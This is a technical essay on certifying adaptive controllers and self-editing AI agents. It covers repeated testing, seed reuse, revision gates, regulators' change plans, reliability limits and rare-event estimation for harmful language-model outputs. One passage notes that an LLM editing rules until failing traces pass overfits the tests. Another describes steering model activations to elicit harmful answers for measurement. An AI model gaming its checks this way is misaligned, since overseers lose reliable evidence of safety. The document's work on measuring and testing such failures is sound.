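*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) describes agents that revise their plans while operating and recheck them after each revision. Each plan is a finite-state automaton, which lists the agent's possible states, the actions it may take in each, and the conditions for moving between them. Before release, a model checker confirms that the plan satisfies its properties, such as never deleting a user's file. After each small edit the agent makes in operation, the model checker searches the reachable states again. If it finds a violation, it returns an example of a forbidden sequence of actions, which helps in choosing a different edit or a repair.

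The difficulty with testing every revision is speed. In Gordon's example of a planetary mission, one rover collects samples, a second carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. A change to one rover's plan can break a rule about how all three coordinate, so the agents have to check the combined plan, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon proves that some kinds of edit can never break certain classes of property, so they need no new check. For other edits, incremental algorithms recheck only part of the plan. One of them was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything again.

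Exemptions for harmless edits work for Gordon's properties, which hold for every run that the plan permits, but they don't carry over to probabilities estimated from sampled runs. If no permitted sequence of actions can break a "never" rule, an edit that only removes permitted actions can't change that. Such an edit also can't raise a worst-case probability over all permitted actions, as long as the controller still has an action in every state. But a sampled certificate describes what the controller actually does, and removing an action can make that behavior riskier. For example, removing the wholesaler's option to cut orders raises its risk from 0.65% to 3.0%.

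### Twenty attempts at the same test

Testing every revision is not enough if the firm also uses the tests to decide which revision to keep. Under the zero-failure rule, 59 clean runs certify α = 0.05 at δ = 0.05. A controller that fails just over 5% of the time passes with probability of about 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. Suppose developers write 20 such controllers and test each on its own 59 independent runs. The probability that at least one passes is about 1 − (1 − 0.0485)²⁰ = 0.63. The firm will therefore probably certify a controller that fails too often, even though each test's error probability is below δ.

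The same thing happens when the attempts are spread over time. If an agent proposes a revision this bad every week, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 92%.

Splitting δ equally over the 20 controllers leaves 0.0025 for each, which requires 117 clean runs per controller instead of 59. If the number of revisions isn't known in advance, the firm can allow revision number j an error probability of 6δ/(π²j²), because these probabilities add up to δ even if the revisions never stop. The first revision then needs 69 clean runs, the twentieth 185 and the hundredth 248. Choosing the best of the 20 on development seeds and testing only that one needs fewer test runs, because it can use the whole of δ and so requires only 59 fresh clean runs. If that controller fails, testing a second choice counts as another attempt.

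Selection does less harm when the probabilities are computed from a model. The manager program of Arya and colleagues picks the stored rule list with the largest safety margin. It does not need to correct for this selection, because the model checker's bounds contain no sampling error, but it can still pick a list whose margin is large only because the model is wrong.

### Seeds that the developers have seen

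In these calculations, every controller had fresh seeds. Developers often rerun the seeds that exposed a fault, which helps with debugging but can't be used to certify the repair. Suppose a controller fails on 6 of 59 seeds, and the developers add six special cases, each triggered by the opening stock and first day's demand of one failing year. The repaired controller will certainly pass on the same 59 seeds, although it still fails in about 10% of new years. It would pass on all of 59 fresh seeds only 0.2% of the time. Few developers would do this deliberately, but an LLM that edits rules until the failing traces pass can produce much the same result.

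The harm from reusing seeds depends on how much the developers learn from each test. Suppose they try up to 20 revisions on the same seeds, stop at the first pass, and learn only that each earlier revision failed. They could have written all 20 revisions in advance, because every result before they stopped was "fail". Splitting δ equally among the 20 revisions therefore still works, and 117 clean runs are enough. But if they also learn how many runs failed, each revision can depend on all the earlier counts. Correcting for every controller they might have written then takes about 3,000 seeds, more than the 2,340 needed to test each of the 20 revisions on new seeds. If they read the traces, the number of possible controllers becomes too large for this correction to be useful.

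The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, is a compromise. Developers ask a program for averages, such as the share of years in which cash falls below $10,000, and never see the held-out runs. The program calculates each average on both the development runs and the held-out runs. If the two roughly agree, it returns the development figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they don't, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Developers can ask for a very large number of averages as long as few of them differ between the two sets of runs.

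For guardrails, the noise and the tolerance must be much smaller than α, so a tolerance of 1% requires a large held-out set. In a simulator, running fresh seeds usually takes less compute. The method is more useful when runs are scarce, as with flights of a real aircraft or conversations that people have to label.

Withholding results altogether is simpler. Arya and colleagues divided their held-out maps into validation maps, which they looked at while developing their prompts, and test maps, which they used for the main results. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) hid the outcomes of held-out episodes from the agent that repairs a hotel-pricing policy. The agent receives summaries of how the policy's prices differ from those of a benchmark policy across dates, room inventory and market regions. It is not given the benchmark's actions or code, or any reward figures,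 and it may make only limited edits to a table of target actions. The 5,000 held-out episodes can therefore still fairly test the finished policy.

### Repairing one rule at a time

Garrone restricts the edits as well. The controller is a finite list of symbolic rules, and explicit diagnostic conditions detect particular kinds of failure. Each kind of failure leads to a predefined edit, which adds a rule, deletes one or changes the order of priority. The repaired controller then runs on held-out seeds or from cloned initial states. The inventory benchmark produced three outcomes:

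- No single edit could repair failures caused by a lack of resources.
- Some edits gave a partial repair, which the protocol rejected because the new controller violated a threshold or guardrail.
- One edit repaired excessive swings in order size.

The successful repair fixed a fault that Garrone had created by removing a smoothing rule, so a single edit was likely to be enough. The rejections are more informative because they show that the protocol screens out edits that improve one thing but damage another. Garrone presents the work as a contribution to method, tested on a stylised benchmark. It doesn't show how often single edits can repair faults in working systems.

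A predefined list of edits also makes selection easy to correct for. Suppose the wholesaler's designers allow 100 single edits and fix the list before drawing the test seeds. Splitting δ = 0.05 over the 100 edits requires 757 clean runs for α = 0.01, compared with 299 for a single controller. The firm can then test every edit on the same seeds, look at the results and deploy any edit that passes. Allowing two edits in a row gives 10,000 combinations but raises the required number of clean runs to only 1,215. An LLM that can freely rewrite its own prompt has no predefined list of edits to split δ over.

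### Two gates for an agent that edits itself

For those agents, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that compares each revision with the version it would replace. A harness is everything around the language model, including its prompts, code and tools. The agent edits the harness in response to failed tasks, while the model stays the same. An edit that fixes those failures may make the agent fail at tasks it used to complete.

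Let Z be the current agent's failure rate. The change in its average reward has two parts:

overall change = contribution of failed tasks + (1 − Z) × average change on successful tasks

Suppose Z = 0.2, and the revision changes the expected reward on previously successful tasks by at most d = 0.05 on average, in either direction. In the worst case, every change is a loss, which lowers the overall expected reward by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The revision is therefore an improvement if the previously failed tasks add more than 0.04 to the overall expected reward.

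The two gates apply this reasoning to estimates. The estimated contribution of the failed tasks must reach a threshold τ, and the estimated change on successful tasks must not exceed d. The threshold must also leave a positive margin after allowing for estimation error:

margin = τ − ε₁ − (1 − Z + ε₂)(d + ε₃)

Here Z is an estimate, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ bound the errors in the contribution, the failure rate and the change on successful tasks. If each bound is 0.01, τ must exceed 0.0586 instead of 0.04.

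The rule limits the probability of adopting a revision whose true gain is below the margin. Over a series of revisions, Cai and colleagues add up these error probabilities. If the sum is at most 0.05, then with 95% probability the total improvement is at least the sum of the adopted revisions' margins. This holds even though each revision depends on the results of earlier ones, because adding error probabilities doesn't require independence.

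The firm must refresh its reference data whenever it adopts a new agent, because the new agent fails on different tasks and has a different average score. Suppose successive versions succeed on 70%, 80% and 75% of tasks. A tester who still uses the first version as the baseline would approve the third, although it is worse than the second.

The theory is about average reward, not the guardrail itself. If the wholesaler's reward is 1 for a solvent year and 0 otherwise, raising the average reward lowers the probability of insolvency. An initial certificate then also covers later versions, once the firm adds up the error probabilities. But if the reward is profit, the average can rise while insolvency becomes more common.

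The two-gate rule also can't validate improvements above a certain success rate. If each task either succeeds or fails, d is 0.05 and the combined estimation error is 0.02, an agent that already succeeds on 93.3% of tasks can gain at most 6.7 percentage points. The rule deducts 4.7 points for possible losses and 2 for error, which leaves no room to validate an improvement. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit with a second rule that deducts the losses measured for the particular candidate, plus an error allowance, instead of the full d. The second rule is limited by the precision of the estimates. They prove that, for a given failure rate, the minimum number of test runs rises, in the worst case, in inverse proportion to the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one.

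In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, a cautious test rejected most of the promising revisions. The target was a contribution of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and an average change of at most 0.50 on successful ones. Three methods produced 288 revisions, and 95 of them appeared to meet this target in later evaluations on separate tasks. Only two of these had passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks in each of four settings. One rejected revision had an estimated contribution of 0.146, but its lower confidence bound was 0.038, below the 0.05 target. Further runs on the separate tasks confirmed that it was an improvement.

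That target is less strict than the theory requires. With d = 0.50, a contribution of 0.05 guarantees an overall improvement only if the agent fails on more than 90% of tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of small validation sets than about the safety of the revisions that pass.

The main objection to retesting is that the old version stays in use while the evidence is collected, even if it is the more dangerous of the two. A wholesaler whose present controller fails in 5% of years may be better off with a revision that probably fails in 2%, although neither qualifies for a certificate at 1%. Deciding whether to switch requires a comparison of the two controllers, because testing each against the 1% limit doesn't show which is safer.

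### Evidence gathered after the choice

Sometimes the revision changes φ instead of the controller. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) considers an AI component that proposes new versions of a monitored rule. For example, a hospital may require staff to record an intervention within a set time after a low-oxygen alert, in at least 90% of cases. If staffing changes, the AI may propose a different time limit. An AI free to change any part of the rule could remove every violation by weakening it, so the designers fix the triggers and responses as a protected core and set the permitted range of time limits and success rates. A separate program decides whether a proposal takes effect.

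Only cases that begin after the program selects a proposal count as evidence for it. The program tests at most one proposal per version of the rule, and if the proposal never passes, the current version stays in force. The error probabilities for all versions together must stay within a lifetime limit. Each case stays under the version in force when it began, so a later revision can't make a late response count as timely.

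Lanotte's main warning is that a high overall success rate can hide failures in the protected core. Suppose 5% of alerts belong to that core, and staff miss the deadline for all of them but meet it for 98% of the others. The overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%, so the rule seems to meet its 90% requirement. Lanotte therefore requires a second lower bound for the protected cases alone.

With a required success rate of 90% and an error probability of 0.0125, this second bound requires 928 protected cases without a failure. If one case in a hundred is protected, the program has to observe 92,800 cases on average. The zero-failure rule would require only 42 protected cases, but it assumes independent outcomes and a sample size fixed in advance. Lanotte's bound allows each outcome to depend on earlier ones and lets the program check after every case. In a simulation with independent outcomes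 and a true success rate of 98%, it required a median of 1,461 cases, compared with 240 for an exact binomial test that also checked repeatedly.

Even this certificate covers only the cases in the test. Extending it to cases after the new rule takes effect requires assuming that conditions stay the same.

A guarantee that holds for every possible revision needs no new evidence after developers choose a revision. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) adds learned adjustments to a deployed neural network whose weights stay fixed. A checker tests whether the new output gives every class at least 37% of the probability that the original network gave it. If the check fails, the system returns the original output for the whole request. The 37% limit therefore holds for every output, whichever adjustment the developers choose.

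Choosing among versions affects estimates of how often the adjustments make predictions noticeably worse. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez calibrated several versions before choosing one. They point out that a calibration guarantee for a version fixed in advance doesn't apply to one chosen this way. The chosen version needs either fresh calibration after the choice or a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once. They therefore froze it and audited it on 2,048 new requests. The 95% upper bound on the share of requests with a noticeable loss was 0.95%, within their limit of 2%.

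### Staying close to a tested controller

Another way to avoid a full retest is to limit how far the new controller can depart from the old one. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, in *SPoRt*, do this for controllers that choose actions at random with known probabilities. Suppose that, in every situation, the new controller chooses each action with at most r times the old probability. A run's probability is a product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses, so any particular run of T steps becomes at most rᵀ times as likely. Adding up all the runs that violate φ gives

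new failure probability ≤ rᵀ × old failure probability

The developers know this bound before the new controller acts. The bound covers every controller within the limit, so they can try thousands of revisions without correcting for selection.

But rᵀ grows quickly. If the wholesaler's tested controller has a failure probability of at most 0.5%, r can be at most 1.0028 to keep the bound at 1% over 250 days. An order size that the old controller chose 20% of the time could then rise to only 20.06%. The limit must also be relative to the controller that was originally tested. If ten successive revisions each use the full allowance relative to the one before, each doubles the bound, which grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

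In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs gave an upper bound of 0.9% on the base controller's failure probability. To keep T small, the group made the robot choose actions one tenth as often and limited each run to 21 steps. With r = 1.12, the guaranteed bound rose to about 10%, and the average successful run became 2.1% shorter. At r = 1.25, the bound reached 100%. The controllers were much safer than that bound implies, since 1,000 test runs at each setting over the same range of r gave upper bounds of around 2.5%.

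Training the controller with the limit in place also helped. At r = 100, this reduced the average number of steps from 14.0 to 12.0, and the upper bound from test runs was still about 2.5%. A controller trained without regard to safety and limited only afterwards took 11.3 steps but violated the property far more often. Testing the revised controller gave a much more useful bound than calculating one from r.

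*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the old controller to decide how far the new one may depart from it. Suppose the wholesaler's old controller chooses an aggressive buying plan in 10% of years and a cautious plan in the rest. The firm becomes insolvent in 5% of aggressive years and 0.5% of cautious ones, or 0.95% of years overall. A new controller would choose the aggressive plan in 40% of years. We can estimate its risk from the old data by giving aggressive years four times their original weight and cautious years two thirds of theirs, which yields 2.3%.

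If the firm tolerates a 2% risk, it can cap the new controller's probability of choosing each plan at three times the old controller's. This reduces the aggressive share from 40% to 30%. Rescaling the two shares to add up to 100% then gives one third aggressive and two thirds cautious, with a risk of exactly 2%.

With real data, these risks are estimates, and choosing the highest cap that looks safe tends to select one whose risk has been underestimated. Prinster and colleagues instead start with the lowest cap and raise it until the estimated risk, including an allowance for the next unseen case, exceeds the tolerance. They then use the last cap before that point. Their theorem bounds the expected loss by the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much one calibration point can change the chosen cap. It assumes that the old controller already meets the tolerance and that the weights for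 the old data are exact, though in practice they approximate these weights. Like the conformal guarantees for monitors, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and situations.

Two of the experiments test the method on controllers that change. In the first, a program chose which data to collect for three prediction tasks, and the method kept the rate of forbidden choices at its target of 20%. Prediction error fell, in some cases further than without the restriction. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of a molecular design problem. Without the method, nearly 80% of its proposals eventually broke the constraints. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because fewer evaluations went to unusable sequences. These results support the method as a way to manage exploration, but they provide little evidence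 about guardrails with α = 0.01, for which the old data must contain enough of the rare failures that the new controller would make more common.

### Medical devices and aircraft

Regulators also have to decide when a revision needs a new approval. In the United States, a December 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024 on devices with AI software, the plan should describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission.

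The FDA thus approves the test in advance, and the manufacturer applies it to each revision. A plan that allows repeated retraining raises the same problem as the 20 controllers. To keep its error rate from rising, the plan has to specify which data each retest uses and how many times the manufacturer may try again after a failure.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more restrictive. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and excludes models that keep learning in operation. A learned autopilot that updates itself in the air and resets before every flight would count as frozen in a sampling test, but not under the concept paper, which offers it no route to approval.

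## How small a failure probability can be established

A limit of one insolvent year in a hundred (α = 0.01) may suit a single wholesaler. But if a vendor sells the same controller to a thousand firms, that limit allows ten insolvencies a year on average. If insolvencies are independent, the chance that all thousand firms survive a given year is then about 0.004%. A shared recession would concentrate the insolvencies in a few bad years without changing the average.

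### Choosing α

A vendor that can accept one insolvency in ten years across all its customers has 10,000 firm-years to cover, so it needs α = 0.0001. Language model providers have far more runs to cover. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that gets a million queries a day and answers each harmfully with probability one in a million. It produces one harmful answer a day on average. Their formula gives this average, but they present it as the probability of at least one harmful answer a day, which is actually 63%.

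The right α also depends on how much harm one violation does and on what the controller replaces. Suppose an insolvency costs $2 million and the controller earns $30,000 a year more than the firm's current buyer. The firm then breaks even if the controller adds 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. If human buyers ruin 2% of such firms each year, a controller that ruins 1% is an improvement, and a firm that insists on 0.01% keeps the riskier human buyer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about surgery, where people fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

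Their best-known figure is the limit for civil airliners, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, a rate at this limit gives a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such failure. The limit is not excessively strict, because an airliner has many critical systems. The table compares the limit with other figures. Those for airliners, trains and nuclear plants date from 1993, and the last column applies the zero-failure rule.

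| Setting | Failure probability or rate | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety software in UK nuclear plants | no claim better than 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| IEC 61508 (functional safety), lowest level | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| IEC 61508, highest level | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3 × 10⁸ hours (34,000 years) |
| Human drivers in the United States, 2013 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile | 275 million miles |
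| Civil airliners | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ hours (340,000 years) |
| A processor for urban trains | 10⁻¹² per hour | 3 × 10¹² hours (340 million years) |

The airliner limit excluded software faults. The aviation guidance on software that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no failure rate, because its drafters found no method whose results they could trust. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 does highly recommend probabilistic testing for software at its highest safety integrity level, but recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

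### Why testing runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Observing a single failure would take 10¹⁰ hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would reduce this to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

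The calculation assumes that every input has the same chance of causing a failure. A controller that learns in flight violates this assumption, and Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate would require even more testing. Testers can avoid the assumption by counting whole flights as trials, but each trial then takes ten hours.

Repairing faults as they are found doesn't shorten the required testing much. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after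 130 failures it was about 70 times that estimate. Common faults show up first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

Engineers can instead run three separately written programs and take the majority output. If each program fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². At one input per second, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, it could be as high as 0.01 per hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict.

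A test of feasible length also cannot establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the voting system would fail at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of coinciding errors is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test will still probably show none.

A probability computed from a model avoids the wait but depends on the model being right. Littlewood and Strigini describe how to account for this cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever the model's assumptions are false. Suppose the calculation gives 10⁻⁹ per mission, and engineers are 99.9% sure that the assumptions hold for that mission. The cautious figure is then about one in a thousand. Almost all of it comes from doubt about the model, so reducing the computed risk to 10⁻¹² would make no noticeable difference.

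Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run faster than real time. If a system takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their 1.14 million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because flight control needs at least ten inputs per second, but it applies to the wholesaler's controller, which decides once a day. If a simulator takes one second per trading year, three million clean runs for α = 10⁻⁶ take 35 days on one processor core, or 50 minutes on a thousand. Three billion runs for α = 10⁻⁹ take 35 days on a thousand cores. That many runs is feasible, but the certificate applies to the real system only as far as the simulator represents it accurately.

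### Hundreds of millions of miles

Tests on public roads can't run faster than real time. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that showing how rarely automated vehicles kill or injure people would take hundreds of millions of test miles, or even hundreds of billions for some claims. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

The table's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. If automated cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it would take 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, to show with 95% confidence that they are safer. The distance is much longer because the two death rates are so similar.

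The argument applies to what a company can show before release. A commercial fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in less than two years, but 5 billion would take 33 years. By then, passengers would already have been exposed to the risk that the test was meant to measure. Frequent updates add another difficulty, because the miles would be spread across a series of different controllers.

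One response is to expand use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which early deployments are small enough to limit harm. Each stage without an accident then helps justify a somewhat larger one.

### What prior knowledge adds

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the controller is good enough, which the 95% confidence of the zero-failure rule does not. It needs a prior distribution describing what the assessor believed before the test.

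With a uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After n clean runs, the density of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Scaling it to a total of one gives (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the area up to α is

Pr(p ≤ α | n clean runs) = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹

For α = 0.01 and n = 299, the result is 95.1%. The formula differs from the confidence calculation only in using n + 1 instead of n, so a Bayesian with this prior needs one fewer run. This agreement can be misleading, because a uniform prior gives only a one in a billion chance that p is below 10⁻⁹, which is strongly pessimistic for any carefully built system. It also implies that after 299 years without failure, the chance of another 299 is only about one half. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same even odds for continuous operation, using a prior meant to express complete ignorance.

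A more favourable prior reduces the number of runs needed, but the assessor has to justify it. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, instead of a full prior distribution. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs but gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to automated vehicles.

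Suppose the wholesaler's engineers are 90% confident, before any test, that the controller meets a design goal of p ≤ 0.001. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at 0.001 and the remaining 10% just above the limit of 0.01, where clean runs do least to rule it out. The odds start at 9 to 1 in the controller's favour, and each clean run multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Reaching 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, takes 83 clean runs. If the engineers are only 50% confident before testing, it takes 326, and at 10% it takes 569.

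Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. The design goal is a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who begins 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality to conclude with 95% probability that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The classical test needs 275 million miles, and an assessor who begins only 10% confident needs 476 million.

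No amount of failure-free driving supports a claim stricter than the design goal, because the stated beliefs don't distinguish between rates below it. The method therefore doesn't remove the sceptics' problem at 10⁻⁹, since the assessor must already have good grounds, from a source other than the test, to believe that the system meets 10⁻⁹ or better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these grounds could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, together with the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such records are strong enough. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12, or about 92%.

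Another weakness appears when failures occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 43 deaths, showing that the cars' fatality rate is 20% below the human rate would require 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. They contrast this with the classical figure of 5 billion, but that is the distance needed to show only that the cars are safer than people. For the 20% claim, an exact classical bound also requires about 6.4 billion miles.

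Their figure of 78.9 billion miles depends heavily on the lowest fatality rate they consider physically possible, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The least favourable prior puts the 90% belief at this value, and 43 deaths would be almost impossible at that rate. If the lowest rate is 10⁻¹² instead, the same formula gives about 45 billion miles. An assessor could easily choose either value without thinking the choice important.

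*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, under conservative assumptions, a growing record without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence if test runs may be dependent. A reliable controller would produce a long record without failures, but so would tests that mostly repeat one another. In some of the paper's scenarios, an assessor is more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none.

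The amount of testing a revised version needs also depends on prior confidence. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and engineers are 99% sure that version B is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that B needs another 19 million miles. If the engineers are only 80% sure, B needs 170 million, more than A needed from scratch. This is because the engineers were 90% sure at the start that A met the design goal, but for B they have only the weaker belief that it is no worse than A.

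Even a careful prior can't make up for missing detail in the data. Salako and Muhammad examine a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. A log may record that the monitor was wrong but not whether it braked for nothing or failed to brake for a pedestrian. They show that using such logs in ways that seem cautious can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

### Making failures happen more often

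When ordinary simulation would take too long, testers can use importance sampling to make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate for the change. They draw runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, and weight each run by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

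Suppose the wholesaler becomes insolvent only if its three largest customers all pay late in the same year. Each does so with probability 0.01, independently, so p is 10⁻⁶. In the proposal, each pays late with probability 0.5, and one run in eight ends in insolvency. Each of these runs has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. If 125 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is

125 × 0.000008 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶

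The standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need 143 million runs to be as precise.

Now suppose the firm can fail in a second way. One year in 20,000, the bank withdraws the firm's credit line. This ruins the firm only if all three customers have paid on time, because the controller has then spent the money on stock. The true failure probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The testers didn't think of this kind of failure, so the proposal leaves withdrawals equally rare and makes prompt payment by all three customers much less common. In 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing even one such failure is 0.6%. The testers will almost certainly report 10⁻⁶ with an error of 8%, when the true value is 50 times higher.

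If the failure does appear, its weight is (0.99/0.5)³, or 7.8, and the estimate jumps to 0.008, about 160 times too high. Importance sampling is still correct on average over many repetitions, because a few very large overestimates balance many underestimates. A tester who runs it once will usually get an underestimate and can't detect the problem from the reported error, which reflects only the failures in the sample.

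A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the original distribution. If half of them come from it, no weight can exceed 2. This prevents large overestimates but does little to find failures that the proposal rarely samples. With 1,000 runs split this way, kinds of failure that never appeared could still have a combined probability of up to 0.6% at 95% confidence. Importance sampling therefore gives large speed-ups only for failures that the proposal makes more common.

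Splitting divides the path to failure into levels and needs no proposal. The tester chooses the levels, such as cash below $50,000, then below $40,000, and so on down to zero. Whenever a run reaches a level, the program saves the run's state and restarts many copies from there with fresh random numbers. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, the failure probability over six levels is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 runs started at each level, this takes 6,000 partial runs and has a relative error of roughly 23%. Ordinary simulation would need about 19 million runs to get the same error. For an adaptive controller, the saved state must include everything the controller has learned so far.

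Splitting works if runs approach failure gradually. It doesn't help if the bank's action takes the firm from $60,000 to insolvency in one day. This seriously limits its use for software, which, according to Littlewood and Strigini, tends to fail because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because some measurable stress has become too high.

Salako and Muhammad cite several uses of rare-event simulation in testing automated vehicles, and note that these methods usually need a validated model of traffic or detailed, classified data. Rare-event simulation therefore works best where engineers already understand how the system fails.

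### Rare outputs of language models

Language models suit importance sampling in one respect. The program can calculate the exact probability of any output under both the original model and an altered one, so it can compute the weights without modeling the outside world.

Angell and colleagues first showed that the usual safety tests miss rare harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful one. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of requests produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

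These figures depend on another language model's judgments of the answers. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. An automated judge's error rate therefore limits how small an α anyone can measure with it.

Angell and colleagues build a proposal by comparing the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then adding the difference as the model generates text, which makes harmful answers more likely. They keep the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by switching back to the original partway through an answer. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The comparison can't confirm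 estimates of much smaller probabilities, because the reference estimates used 10,000 samples, in which an event with probability 10⁻⁴ appears only once on average.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ by retraining the model to produce the event more often. An answer's weight is a product over all its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model generates one at a time, so small changes to the model can produce very large weights. If the retrained model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% less likely than the original does, the answer gets a weight of about 23,000. Training also tends to concentrate on the easiest way to produce the event, as in the wholesaler's case. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise large departures from the original model, and strengthen the penalty when a few samples start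 to dominate the estimate.

They tested the method on more than 300 events for which they had independent estimates. In the setting easiest to verify, where the event is that certain tokens appear, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the reference value. If the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the true value could easily be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so a certificate would need a wide margin.

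The models were small, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate was for one fixed prompt. The group could also check its estimates independently, but nobody has an independent estimate of how often an agent deletes a production database. An agent's run also includes responses from other software, and the program can't calculate the probabilities of those responses.

Researchers have also applied splitting to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies conditional probabilities over a series of score levels. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. They judge that likelihood from the model's internal representations,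 so a kind of failure that leaves no early trace there would receive no extra sampling.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate the probability that the model responds with a given behaviour to each of several hundred queries, then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value among many more queries. They assume that the negative logarithm of this maximum shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The negative base-10 logarithm falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Reducing it by a third twice more gives predicted maximums of 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

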